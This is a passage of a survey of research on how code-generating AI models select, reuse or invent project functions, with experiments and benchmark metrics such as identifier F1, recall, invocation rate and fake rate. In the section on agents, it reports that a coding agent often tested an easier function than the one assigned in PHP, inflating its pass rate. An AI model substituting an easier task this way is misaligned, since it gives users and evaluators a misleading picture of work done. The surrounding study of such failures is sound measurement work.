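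The combined score brought only a small gain. On DevEval, with GPT-4o-mini writing the code, TICoder passed 31.01% of tasks on the first attempt. It passed 30.25% using only the descriptions and 30.19% using only the code, about 15 fewer of the 1,825 tasks in each case. Leaving the test cases out of the final prompt had a larger effect, lowering the pass rate to 27.78%. Nan and colleagues report only pass rates, so the effect of the combined score on selection recall is unknown.

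TICoder also picks a function for every step, even if the repository has none that fits. This matters because 27% of the functions in DevEval are standalone, according to a figure Nan and colleagues cite. A ranking tool that always returns its best match cannot invent a function, but it can recommend an irrelevant one. A minimum score, like the probability threshold in dependency prediction, lets a system return nothing.

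Another of their cases shows why an invalid-name rate would be useful. A simpler search system they used for comparison produced code that called `_hadoop_streaming_jar()` where the project's own code calls `get_hadoop_streaming_jar()`. They describe this as using the wrong function, but do not say whether `_hadoop_streaming_jar()` exists. If it does, the model picked the wrong existing function, but if it doesn't, the model invented a method, and checking the name against an index would have caught the error.

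*MRCoder*, by Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), uses drafts to filter an existing list of search results:

1. BM25 retrieves between three and ten functions and classes, which the system divides into groups of up to four.
2. A small model writes one draft of the answer for each group.
3. A program extracts the calls from each draft and keeps the items in that group that define or call the same functions. It also keeps the item whose text is most similar to the draft.
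4. A larger model writes the final code using only the items that remain.

The drafts may contain invented names, but these do little harm at this stage. The program uses the names only to search for matching real functions, and an invented name usually matches nothing.

In one task, the model had to write a function called `minor_third(note)`. The search returned the definition of `get_interval`, which the task needed, along with several similarly named items, such as `third` and `minor_triad`. Systems that passed all their search results to the model produced calls that did not fit the project, including `intervals.minor_third(note)`. MRCoder's draft called `get_interval`, so the filter kept that definition and removed the distracting ones.

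With ten retrieved items, filtering raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate on CoderEval's Python tasks from 33.5% to 38.7%. Matching calls was usually the more useful part of the filter. On DevEval with three retrieved items, the pass rate fell from 19.9% to 14.8% without call matching and to 17.3% without the similarity check. But with DeepSeek-Coder, results on CoderEval were slightly better without call matching when the search returned three or five items. The MRCoder experiments did not measure how often the drafts or the final code contained invented names.

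### Asking a model for names

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a system that writes programs for analysing particle collisions. The system has a library of helper functions for tasks such as combining two particles into one system. In an earlier version, a model with 14 billion parameters rarely produced a usable program from the user's description alone. The model called helpers incorrectly, left out necessary calls, or wrote its own versions of existing helpers.

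The new version adds a separate selection step. A registry lists each helper's name, category, purpose, keywords, aliases and dependencies. A model reads the user's description and the registry, then lists the relevant helpers. A second model call writes the program using this list and the helper library. The selector is told to use exact names and not to invent, rename, shorten or alias them. The ban on aliases is necessary because the model could copy them from the registry. Hammad and Nojiri repeat some of the rules because small models tend to need the reminder.

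Hammad and Nojiri did not test the selector without these rules or report how often it broke them, so the effect of the rules on the invalid-name rate is unknown. Instead, they measured whether repeated runs selected the same helpers, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of helpers that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Across five analyses, the average similarity ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 0.95 to 1.00 for a 70-billion-parameter model. They point out that a stable selection can still be wrong. For example, a selector that invented the same helper in every run would get a perfect score.

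There is some indirect evidence that invented helpers were rare in the finished programs. In a later test with a 14-billion-parameter model, all 50 programs ran at the first attempt, and a call to a missing helper would normally have stopped them. Running did not make them right. For one analysis, eight of ten programs measured the distance to the most energetic jet of a certain type, when the user had asked for the closest one. (A jet is a narrow spray of particles.)

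A program can also check the names after the model has written them. *CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) does this to find the functions that a developer must change to fix a bug, a problem much like selecting functions to call. A model first picks up to 15 files. The program then lists functions, methods and classes from the highest-ranked files and related code, typically more than 300, with their signatures and short summaries. The model names about seven starting points from this list. For each one, it also requests a type of related code, such as the functions that call it or that it calls.

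CuraLoc discards any identifier in the answer that is not on the list. It then fetches the source code of the remaining selections and their requested neighbours, and the model ranks up to ten places to edit. On 454 real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, CuraLoc with GPT-5.2 ranked the right function first in 59.3% of cases. LocAgent, which explores the code step by step, did so in 53.8% and used about ten times as many tokens. The main results do not show how many invented identifiers the check against the list removed.

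A model can also choose the right function but write its name in a format that the surrounding system cannot parse. In *BLAGENT*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) built a system that finds the files responsible for a bug, and passed its top three files to Agentless, which narrows the search to functions and lines before writing a fix. For a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, Agentless expected a file path on one line and `function: Expr.__eq__` on the next. The model instead wrote `sympy/core/expr.py: Expr.__eq__` on a single line. The function was right, but Agentless could not parse the answer and ended up with no function, so recall fell to zero.

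In one run, Agentless left 177 bugs unfixed, and 44.6% of these failures occurred while it was selecting functions. Al Mamun and Uddin call formatting problems a notable source of these errors, but their breakdown does not count them separately or give a rate of invalid names. In a separate test of function selection, they counted a name as correct if it was any part of the correct name. This rule could credit a model for a shortened name that would fail in a real call.

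Their experiments also show why instructions alone are a weak safeguard. In a simpler version of the system, an embedding search ranked the files and a model then wrote out a new ranking. The prompt told the model to list ten files, using only paths from the search results, but the model often listed fewer. It put the right file first in 67.3% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the search alone. But the right file appeared in the top ten in only 82.3% of cases, down from 87.3%, because the model had left out some real candidates.

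### The limits of a closed list

If a program accepts only names from a fixed list, the selection cannot contain an invented function. This check is worth using because it takes little computation and works even if the model ignores instructions, but it does not ensure that the model chooses well. Warrier and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's choice with a simple rule that took candidates in the order of the file ranking and the source code. The list of candidates and the number selected stayed the same, and every selected name was real. But the share of bugs for which CuraLoc ranked the right function first fell from 67.2% to 42.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bugs.

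A model choosing from a closed list also cannot pick the right answer if the list omits it. The full version of BLAgent gives its model a list of at most 15 files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranked the right file first for about 260 of 300 bugs and lower for about 26 more. For the remaining 14, the right file was not on the list.

Two of those 14 reports asked for new features, so there was no faulty code to find. In five cases, the search found the file where the problem appeared, but the fix belonged in code that this file depended on. In the other seven, the report's wording led the search to the wrong part of the project. One report described inconsistent results when SymPy rounded numbers up. The search returned `integers.py`, which has several rounding methods, but the fix was in `core/mul.py`.

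The rule for building the list of candidates can exclude a function before ranking begins. The dependency prediction of Le-Anh and colleagues considers only the current file and the files it imports. If the shop's checkout does not yet import `shop.utils.money`, `round_price` is not a candidate, however well it fits. The benchmark results may not reveal this weakness, because the tasks come from finished projects whose files often already import what the missing function needs. A programmer adding a feature may not have the needed import yet, and an assistant is most likely to duplicate an existing function in that situation.

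Following the links between functions can recover some of what a selector misses. When CuraLoc added the related code that its model had requested, the share of bugs for which the top ten included every function that needed changing rose from 83.9% to 87.6%. Making the list longer can also help, but it gives the model more to examine. Al Mamun and Uddin extended each of BLAgent's two searches to 50 files for the 12 failures that were not feature requests. The right file turned up in eight of the 12, but the average list grew from 15 files to about 63, too many for the model to examine reliably.

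## Experiments that change what the model is shown

Some researchers test how the code shown to a model affects its answer by repeating the same task and changing only the code or documentation supplied with it. If the answers improve when material is added, that material is the likely cause. The effect may differ for other models, and for coding agents, which choose what to read.

### Writing tests in five languages

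In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked models to write unit tests, short programs that check whether one function works. The tests were for 3,642 functions from open-source projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. Writing a test involves a lot of reuse, because the model has to import the right package, create the objects the function takes as arguments, and call the function correctly.

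The researchers first gave 14 models only the function's code and the signature of its class. An answer passed only if every test in it succeeded, and no model passed more than 27% of the tasks in any language. The researchers then tried four kinds of extra context with three of the models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The table shows Claude's pass rates.

| Context added | Rust | Go | Julia | Ruby | PHP |
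|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 23.7% | 19.9% | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| Types and signatures from a language server | 13.5% | 25.4% | 15.6% | 7.7% | 26.8% |
| Ten pieces of code found with BM25 | 16.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% | 10.4% | 30.0% |
| Ten pieces of code found with embeddings | 17.2% | 30.3% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 31.4% |
| The file containing the function | 21.2% | 34.1% | 24.0% | 16.3% | 31.4% |

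The file was the most useful addition, although embedding search did equally well in PHP. In Ruby, however, the file lowered GPT-5.2's pass rate from 25.8% to 13.0%. The language server's output hardly helped and made the Julia results worse, even though it included exact signatures for the functions that the tested function calls. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that models use such details inconsistently and that too many of them become noise.

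A program then sorted the failures by their error messages. Its API error category covers libraries, functions and attributes that do not exist, as well as wrong signatures. In one Go example, GPT-5.2 wrote `res.Occurrences`, but the field was named `occurrences`, with a lowercase "o".

Adding the file changed the mix of API errors in Go. Invented libraries fell from 23.2% to 3.9% of these errors, while non-existent functions rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. It might seem that fixing one problem had made the other worse. But both figures are shares of the API errors, and the total number of API errors also fell. The paper does not list the counts, but its percentages imply them, since 706 Go functions and three models make 2,118 answers:

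| API errors in Go | Share without the file | Share with the file | Answers without the file | Answers with the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented library | 23.2% | 3.9% | 93 | 12 |
| Non-existent function | 71.2% | 85.9% | 285 | 261 |
| Wrong signature | 5.5% | 10.2% | 22 | 31 |
| All API errors | 100% | 100% | 400 | 304 |

Non-existent functions became slightly rarer, but their share rose because invented libraries almost disappeared. The import lines in a file probably prevented those errors by showing which packages the project uses. Those lines do not list everything each package contains, so the model still had to guess many function names. The program also assigned each answer to only one class, so an answer that had failed on an invented library could move to the next row if it also contained an invented function.

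The other languages did not follow the same pattern. API errors fell from 48% to 36% of all answers in Rust, but rose from 36% to 41% in PHP and from 48% to 50% in Julia. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that the extra context gives models more opportunities to misuse PHP frameworks. Part of the rise may also come from a drop in syntax errors, because PHP reports a missing function only when it runs the line that calls it, and a test with a syntax error never runs. With GPT-OSS, syntax and similar errors fell from 48% to 31% of the PHP answers, while API errors rose from 35% to 54%. In Ruby the overall rate barely changed, although Claude's rate fell from 50% to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose from 23% to 39%.

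The researchers also measured how many answers directly call the function they are meant to test. In one Go example, the model had to test `doSort` but called `Circle`, which uses `doSort` internally. Adding the file lowered the share of Claude's Ruby answers with a direct call from 86% to 53%, although more of the answers passed. Across the benchmark, 9.7% of passing answers did not call the function directly.

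### Missing definitions

The simplest reason for an invented name is that the prompt does not contain the real one. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) tested how often a model misses existing code. CodeGen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 50 functions from ten Python projects, and each prompt contained only the code before the function in its file. The model got 37 wrong, and in 22 of those it missed at least one function or other project element that the developer had used.

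Their remedy is to search again, using the model's own first attempt:

1. A program builds an index of the project's functions, classes and attributes.
2. The model writes a draft from the unfinished code alone.
3. An embedding search compares each line of the draft with the index, and the system adds up to 20 of the closest matches to the prompt as comments.
4. The model writes a new answer. The system can repeat the search with that answer, for up to three rounds.

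The method relies on wrong code often resembling the right code. In the paper's example, the model has to return the documents most relevant to a keyword. Its draft sorts them by `x.score`, which does not exist. Searching with the unfinished code finds only `find_by_keyword`, which that code already calls. Searching with the draft finds `relevance(document, keyword)`, which the model uses in its next answer.

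The paper marks that answer as correct, but as printed it calls `relevance(keyword, doc)`, with the arguments in the wrong order. Both arguments are text, so Python would not raise an error. In another of the paper's examples, seeing the signature did correct the order. The model first wrote `filter_cached(sources, cache)` and then, with the definition in its prompt, `filter_cached(cache, sources)`.

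The main experiment used 440 tasks that the models had not already solved exactly. Without the extra definitions, CodeGen 2.5 exactly reproduced 8.3% of the developers' calls. This rose to 11.6% after a search based on the unfinished code and to 13.4% with the repeated search. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, which used the best of several answers from De-Hallucinator.

Most of the needed definitions never reached the prompt. Eghbali and Pradel inspected 20 tasks for each of four models, and each set of tasks contained 22 to 25 uses of project code. After three rounds, the prompts contained the right definition for only three to six of those uses, one more for each model than after the ordinary search, mainly because the first draft had too little in common with the right answer. The models are old and small, but newer selection methods such as TICoder and MRCoder also search with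 draft code.

### Rare and changing libraries

In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model's ability to call a library without documentation depends on each function's popularity. They wrote 622 short tasks that each required one function from the Python libraries for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They classed functions with up to 10 appearances as rare and those with more than 100 as common.

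A program checked each call by creating an empty function with the real signature and testing whether the call fitted it. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94% of the common functions but only 39% of the rare ones. This comparison alone cannot prove that rarity caused the errors, because rare functions may also be newer or harder to use. Jain and colleagues tried to limit such differences by choosing varied functions at each level of popularity.

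They could test the effect of documentation more directly. With StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, they always supplied the entry for the right function and varied how much of it the model saw:

| Documentation shown | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.8% |
| Name only | 36 | 52.7% |
| Description | 79 | 53.2% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.8% |
| Description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.1% |
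| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8% |

The list of required and optional arguments accounted for most of the difference. For the shop's `round_price`, this suggests that a system short of space should keep the signature and drop the description. But the test measured only whether a call was valid, and a description may matter more when the model has to choose between `round_price` and `truncate_price`.

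Documentation for the wrong function can do considerable harm. Jain and colleagues simulated a search tool that found the right documentation entry half the time. They showed GPT-4o one entry for every task, and also tried showing an entry only when the model seemed to need it.

| Documentation for GPT-4o | Common functions | Rare functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 39% | 66% |
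| Always | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| Only when needed | 94% | 55% | 75% |

GPT-4o did worse overall when given documentation for every task than when given none, because the wrong entries led it to replace calls it could already write correctly. Retrieval stopped harming StarCoder2-3B's use of common functions only when the search found the right entry more than 80% of the time. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) also found that retrieval was particularly useful for less popular libraries.

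The system in the last row first lets the model write a call without help. It then looks up documentation if the function's name is not in an index, or if the model gave any token of the name a probability below 0.8. The probability check can catch a wrong function that does exist, which the index check would miss. With GPT-4o, the system searched for about 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

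A function can also be common in the training data but have since moved. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fast-changing Python libraries for building AI applications. In its opening example, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, but the class had moved to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

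Two researchers checked the imports in 100 programs by models including Mistral and DeepSeek, and found errors in 84. Of the 228 errors, 93 were wrong paths to something that exists, 79 were missing imports and 28 were names of things that don't exist. The rest were outdated or unused imports. The programs used libraries chosen because they change quickly, so error rates would probably be lower with stable ones.

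Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that supplies current documentation and checks the generated code. On 300 tasks, it reduced library errors by 38% to 55% across five models, including GPT-5. The system also corrects errors after the first answer, so the reduction can't be attributed to the documentation alone.

### Misleading code

Context other than wrong documentation can also do harm. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of context from the project itself: the text before the missing function in its file, the five pieces of code most similar to the right answer, and the existing functions that the right answer calls. The paper tested every combination, and the table gives the pass rates for GPT-4o mini's first attempts.

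| Context | CoderEval | RepoExec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 16.62% |
| File | 30.43% | 29.01% |
| Similar code | 20.00% | 16.90% |
| Needed functions | 25.65% | 25.63% |
| File and similar code | 14.35% | 22.53% |
| File and needed functions | 36.52% | 37.75% |
| Similar code and needed functions | 22.17% | 25.36% |
| All three | 19.57% | 29.86% |

Showing the model the file or the needed functions helped, and showing both helped more. But showing similar code along with the file cut the pass rate on CoderEval by more than half, to below the rate with no context. The similar code also made the needed functions less helpful. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the other model in the experiment, also did best with the file and the needed functions.

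Gu and colleagues explain that a project may contain nothing that does a similar job, so the closest match can still be quite different and steer the model towards the wrong solution. Their search even used the correct answer as its query, which no real tool can do. But the five pieces of code also make the prompt longer, and the comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of misleading content. The pass rates also do not show which errors caused the extra failures.

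Similar code sometimes helps. Le-Anh and colleagues, using different models, got better results on RepoExec when they added it to the predicted dependencies. In Le Quang and colleagues' newer experiment, retrieved code raised Claude's pass rate in four of the five languages but lowered GPT-5.2's in Julia and Ruby. They did not combine retrieved code with the file, the combination that hurt results most in Gu and colleagues' experiment, so it is still unclear whether that combination would hurt current models' results as much.

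### Private libraries

A company's internal library combines several of these problems. In a 2026 study of private libraries, Zhang and colleagues tested whether perfect documentation would be enough for models to use such libraries correctly. Since they could not publish a company's code, they used two public libraries that first appeared in 2024 and were unlikely to be known to the tested models: ndonnx, which works with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors.

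Five experienced programmers wrote 356 tasks that required about five to seven library functions each, on average. The models tried each task once without documentation and once with the signatures and descriptions of every function it needed and no others. With the documentation, the models did not have to search for the right functions.

| Model | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, all needed definitions | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, all needed definitions |
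|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 8.1% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 30.0% | 39.0% | 27.2% | 37.9% |

Every model improved, but DeepSeek-V3 still failed more than 60% of the time on both libraries. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did better, but passed only 44.2% on numba-cuda and 48.6% on ndonnx. In the failures Zhang and colleagues examined, the models had often left out a necessary function or called it incorrectly. In one task, the model passed ordinary data to `ndonnx.multiply`, even though the prompt stated that the function needs at least one ndonnx array and described `ndonnx.asarray`, which creates one.

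Zhang and colleagues' results are lower than those of Jain and colleagues, whose small model wrote valid calls for 87% of tasks once it was shown the arguments. But Jain and colleagues checked a single call against a signature, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran whole programs that had to combine several functions and produce the right result.

A model can still invent functions when it is shown a library's full documentation. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete ndonnx documentation and asked it to write 200 exercises with solutions. Of these, 46% contained obvious runtime errors, often because the model called functions that do not exist or misused real ones.

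So they tried training instead. A model generates exercises from the library's documentation, and a series of checks removes solutions that do not parse, fail their tests or do not fit the exercise. The model then trains on what remains. This raised the pass rates of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by about 14 to 32 percentage points. It is less convenient than adding a definition to the prompt, because each library needs a separately trained model.

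*Learning from Execution* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no such training. It argues that a model reading static documentation starts every task as if it had never used the library. The proposed system keeps a memory of which calls worked and which failed when it ran earlier code.

These experiments confirm with newer libraries what the 2024 studies found, that giving models the definitions helps. They also show that better search helps these models only up to a point. However, the experiments tested single answers, and the models could not run their code and correct it. An agent that sees the error from `multiply` could add the missing conversion on its next attempt.

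### Agents that choose their own context

Le Quang and colleagues tested such feedback separately by showing GPT-OSS the error messages from its first answers and letting it try once more. In Go, adding the file had raised the pass rate from 19% to 26%, and the second try raised it to 52%. In the other four languages, the second try raised the pass rate by 9 to 25 percentage points.

They also gave the coding agent Claude Code full access to the repositories, so it could search, read files, and run and correct its tests. Because agents cost more to run, they used a smaller sample of up to five easy and five hard functions from each project. They compared the agent with the same underlying model answering once from a prompt.

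| Language | Pass rate, single answer | Pass rate, agent | Calls the function, single answer | Calls the function, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Rust | 38.5% | 72.3% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| Ruby | 30.0% | 78.6% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| PHP | 48.3% | 59.8% | 98.9% | 27.6% |
| Julia | 45.5% | 72.7% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

The agent passed far more tasks in most languages, but it could also run and repair its code, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of context. Isolating that effect would require comparing agents that have the same tools but different access to the project's files.

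In PHP, the agent often tested an easier function instead of the one it had been given, which explains why its pass rate rose while the share of answers calling the right function fell to 28%. In Julia, the agent sometimes called a function with the right name but ran the wrong version of it. Several versions of a Julia function can share a name, and the types of the arguments determine which one runs. In one task, the agent had to test the version of `Base.iterate` that goes through a list backwards, but it passed an ordinary list, so Julia ran the forward version and the test passed without running the right function. Le Quang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch for 16 functions, all of which a check that only compared names would have missed.

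## Benchmarks and what their scores count

Many benchmarks score reuse by automatically comparing the names in a model's answer with the names in the reference, which is the code the original developer wrote. This kind of check would have missed those Julia mistakes. The benchmarks differ in which names they count and what they divide by, so the same faulty answer can score 0% on one measure and 67% on another.

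### Identifier match

*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains almost 10,000 completion tasks from 1,002 repositories in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. In each task, the model is given the first part of a file and has to finish a statement that uses something defined in another file of the project. To find such statements, the researchers replaced each import from the project with an empty class, then ran a static check for names that had become undefined, since only another file can supply these. They kept only the first use of each name in a file, because a model could copy later uses from it, and dropped any task that a small model solved from the current file alone.

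One task is a test for a class called `CaseConverter`. Given only the test file, the model CodeGen called `convert_camel_to_snake`, a name probably based on the name of the test. The real method is `camel_to_snake`, and the model called it correctly once the prompt included the class.

To score an answer, a program extracts its identifiers (the names of functions, classes, variables and so on) in order, and does the same for the reference. *Identifier exact match* is the share of tasks for which the two lists are the same. *Identifier F1* gives partial credit:

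- precision = matching identifiers / identifiers in the answer
- recall = matching identifiers / identifiers in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The measure comes from *CoCoMIC*, an earlier project in which code from other files improved a model's identifier matching by a relative 28.69%. The table shows StarCoder's (15.5 billion parameters) results on CrossCodeEval's Python tasks. In the last row, the search query included the correct answer, which no real tool would have.

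| Code from other files | Whole statement matches | Identifiers match | Identifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 15.7% | 48.2% |
| Found with BM25 | 15.7% | 24.8% | 55.6% |
| Found with BM25 and the right answer | 21.0% | 30.2% | 59.5% |

A model that cannot see the definition it needs still gets an F1 of 48%. Much of that score probably comes from names that the current file does show, such as local variables, because every identifier has the same weight. The averages also hide many changes in individual results. Between the second row and the third, StarCoder gained 468 correct statements but lost 327 that it had completed correctly before.

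Identifier match has two main weaknesses. Each task has a single reference, so an answer loses points if it uses a different but suitable function or names a variable differently. The answer is also scored without running the code. In the second row, about 9% of answers had the right identifiers but differed from the reference elsewhere, such as in a number or an operator. Some of those answers would work and others would not, but they all get the same score.

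These results are also old. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) reports that completion benchmarks that compare text have lost favour because leading models now get near-perfect scores.

### Recall of reference dependencies

The tasks in *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) are whole functions instead of single statements. The first version has 275 tasks from 25 Python projects created between October 2023 and February 2024, recent enough that the tested models were unlikely to have trained on them. The model receives a signature and a description, sometimes with the surrounding file, and the project's own tests check the result.

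A second score measures reuse. Let N be the set of functions, classes and variables from the project that the reference uses, and Gᵢ the set that the model's i-th answer uses. If the model writes k answers, the score for a task is that of the best one, and the benchmark averages this over all tasks:

Recall@k = average of max(|N ∩ G₁| / |N|, …, |N ∩ Gₖ| / |N|)

Li and colleagues label each dependency with its path, as in `A.py::ClassB::close`, because a project can have many functions called `close`. A call to the wrong `close` therefore does not count, though it would under identifier match.

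| Model and context | Pass rate, one answer | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no context | 7.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4, file above the function | 17.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4, file above and below | 20.7% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder 2 (15B), no context | 6.2% | 24.0% |
| StarCoder 2 (15B), file above the function | 13.5% | 68.6% |
| StarCoder 2 (15B), file above and below | 14.9% | 50.9% |

GPT-4 used more than two-thirds of the right dependencies but passed only a fifth of the tasks. With StarCoder 2, adding the code below the function lowered recall by 18 percentage points, but the pass rate rose slightly.

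Recall also does not penalize anything extra in the answer. A function that calls everything it should, plus ten functions that do not exist, scores 100%. Without context, GPT-4 once made up a field that was supposed to hold a project's cache directories. Recall can fall because the real function is missing from such an answer, but not because of the invented field. The formula is also undefined for the 27% of tasks whose reference uses no project code, since |N| is then zero.

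Counting only the best of several answers inflates the score further. DeepSeek Coder's recall rose from 71.5% with one answer to 86.3% with the best of ten. The lower figure applies to a programmer who accepts the first suggestion, and the answer with the highest recall may not pass the tests.

### Dependency invocation rate

Low recall can mean that the model never saw the right function. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, removed that possibility. Their benchmark, RepoExec, has 355 Python functions, and each prompt already contains the project code that the reference uses directly. The score is the share of these dependencies whose names appear in the answer:

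dependency invocation rate = |N ∩ G| / |N|

G is the set of identifiers in the generated code. The fraction is almost the same as Recall@1, but a low value here means that the model did not use something it had been given.

One kind of prompt was plain code ending with the signature and description of the missing function, and the other added instructions.

| Model | Pass rate, plain code | Invocation rate, plain code | Pass rate, instructions | Invocation rate, instructions |
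|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.1% | 81.4% | 38.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 80.4% | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.6% | 70.9% | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 34.9% | 78.8% | 39.4% | 73.3% |

With instructions, all four models used fewer of the functions they had been given. DeepSeek-V3's invocation rate fell by 18 points, but it solved almost exactly as many tasks, so it must have done some of the work another way. The pass rate alone would not have shown this change. Hai and colleagues found that some models rewrote functions that were already in the prompt, which is the clearest form of missed reuse. However, a low invocation rate does not prove missed reuse, because a good solution may need fewer of the functions.

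A high rate of dependency use on RepoExec is weak evidence that a model reuses code correctly. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini used 75% of the dependencies but passed only 30% of the tasks, and Hai and colleagues report that it often called the dependencies incorrectly. The measure counts names, so a call with the wrong arguments gets full credit. Read literally, the formula also gives credit when a model defines its own `round_price`, because the name appears in the answer. Only 22.8% of RepoExec's tasks involve a dependency from another file, so it tests reuse across a repository less than its name suggests.

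Training can raise the invocation rate with little effect on the pass rate. After Hai and colleagues trained StarCoder 2 on examples that use project functions, it invoked 69.8% of the dependencies, up from 60.6%, but its pass rate rose by less than one point. Showing models their error messages raised the pass rate more. Over three rounds of corrections, GPT-3.5's pass rate rose from 27% to 42%, and its invocation rate by more than seven points.

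### Fake rate

Unlike the measures so far, fake rate checks whether a name exists. In *DI-BENCH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the dependency lists from the build files of 581 Python, C#, Rust and JavaScript projects and asked models to reconstruct them from the source code. The lists cover packages from a public registry (external dependencies) and other components of the same project (internal dependencies).

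fake rate = |G − E| / |G|

G is the set of dependencies the model lists, and E is the subset that exists in the registry or in the project's own directories. A real package with a version number that was never released also counts as fake. The calculation is the same as for the invalid-name rate in selection, applied to build files.

On the smaller Python projects, GPT-4o had a fake rate of 2.8% and a precision of 61.8%. So about 38% of the dependencies it listed were wrong, but nearly all of those were real packages or components that did not belong on the list. Removing the fake dependencies raised the share of Python projects that passed their own tests only from 41.8% to 43.8%, and made no difference in JavaScript. Correcting details such as version numbers raised the share far more, from 42.9% to 55.1% in Python and from 43.2% to 67.4% in JavaScript.

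The fake rate rose sharply when the model saw less of a large project. Given only the import lines, GPT-4o had a fake rate of 3.9% on the smaller Python projects and 23.1% on the larger ones.

A model can also keep its fake rate low by listing few dependencies. On JavaScript projects, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a fake rate of 1.5%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4o. But it found only 16.7% of the needed dependencies, while GPT-4o found 67.7%. The check also accepts any package in the registry, so it would miss invented names that attackers have registered.

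### All four measures on one example

Suppose the reference solution for a task in the shop's code calls three existing functions, A, B and C. A model's answer calls A, B and D, but D does not exist. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count only function names, not other identifiers.

The lists A, B, C and A, B, D are different, so the identifier exact match is 0. Two of the answer's three names are in the reference, and two of the reference's three names are in the answer. Precision and recall are therefore both 2/3, and F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 / (2/3 + 2/3) = 2/3, or 67%. Recall@1 and the invocation rate are also 2/3. One of the three names is invented, giving a fake rate of 1/3, or 33%. (DI-Bench calculates its fake rate for build files, but the formula works for calls too.)

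The next table adds four other answers. E is a real function that does the wrong thing.

| Functions called | Identifier exact match | Identifier F1 | Recall@1 and invocation rate | Fake rate | Likely test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the invented D | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails |
| A, B and the unsuitable E | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% | Fails if a test covers the difference |
| A and B, with C's work written out again | 0% | 80% | 67% | 0% | Passes |
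| A, B, C and the invented D | 0% | 86% | 100% | 25% | Fails |
| A, B and C, but with a missing argument for C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Fails |

Recall is lower for the first answer because C is missing, but D does not affect it. Recall is the same 67% whether an answer invents a function, uses an unsuitable one or rewrites an existing one, and it is 100% for the fourth answer, which would crash. D does lower F1, but E would lower it just as much. Only the fake rate distinguishes D from E, and it is zero for the last answer because all the names in it are real.

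A benchmark therefore needs several of these scores. Running the code reveals the missing argument, and the fake rate identifies invented names. When the tests pass but recall is below 100%, as in the third row, the model may have either missed a function it should have reused or used a legitimate alternative, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

### Delulu's planted errors

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, avoid the problem of interpreting a wrong answer by planting the errors themselves. Each of their 1,951 samples is a real source file with a gap, a correct completion and a faulty one. The two completions differ in a single element. The samples cover C++, C#, Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, and each type of error corresponds to a particular runtime error, named here as in Python:

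| Type | Samples | Runtime error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 478 | `ImportError` | `from Pillow import Image` instead of `from PIL import Image` |
| Method | 461 | `AttributeError` | `df.remove_nulls()`, which the pandas library does not have |
| Parameter | 435 | `TypeError` | `nullable=False` passed to a function that does not accept it |
| Undefined variable | 577 | `NameError` | `description=approval_default`, with no such variable in the file |

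The import example is a natural mistake because programmers install the package as Pillow but import it as `PIL`.

The researchers built the collection in six steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took completions from public GitHub code and changed one element in each. Its instructions were to make the result plausible and leave everything else alone.
2. Four models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7) judged each completion, correct and faulty, without knowing which was which.
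3. A program grouped the judges' mistakes by the reasoning they had given, and searched for similar code from which to make new samples. This loop ran for three rounds.
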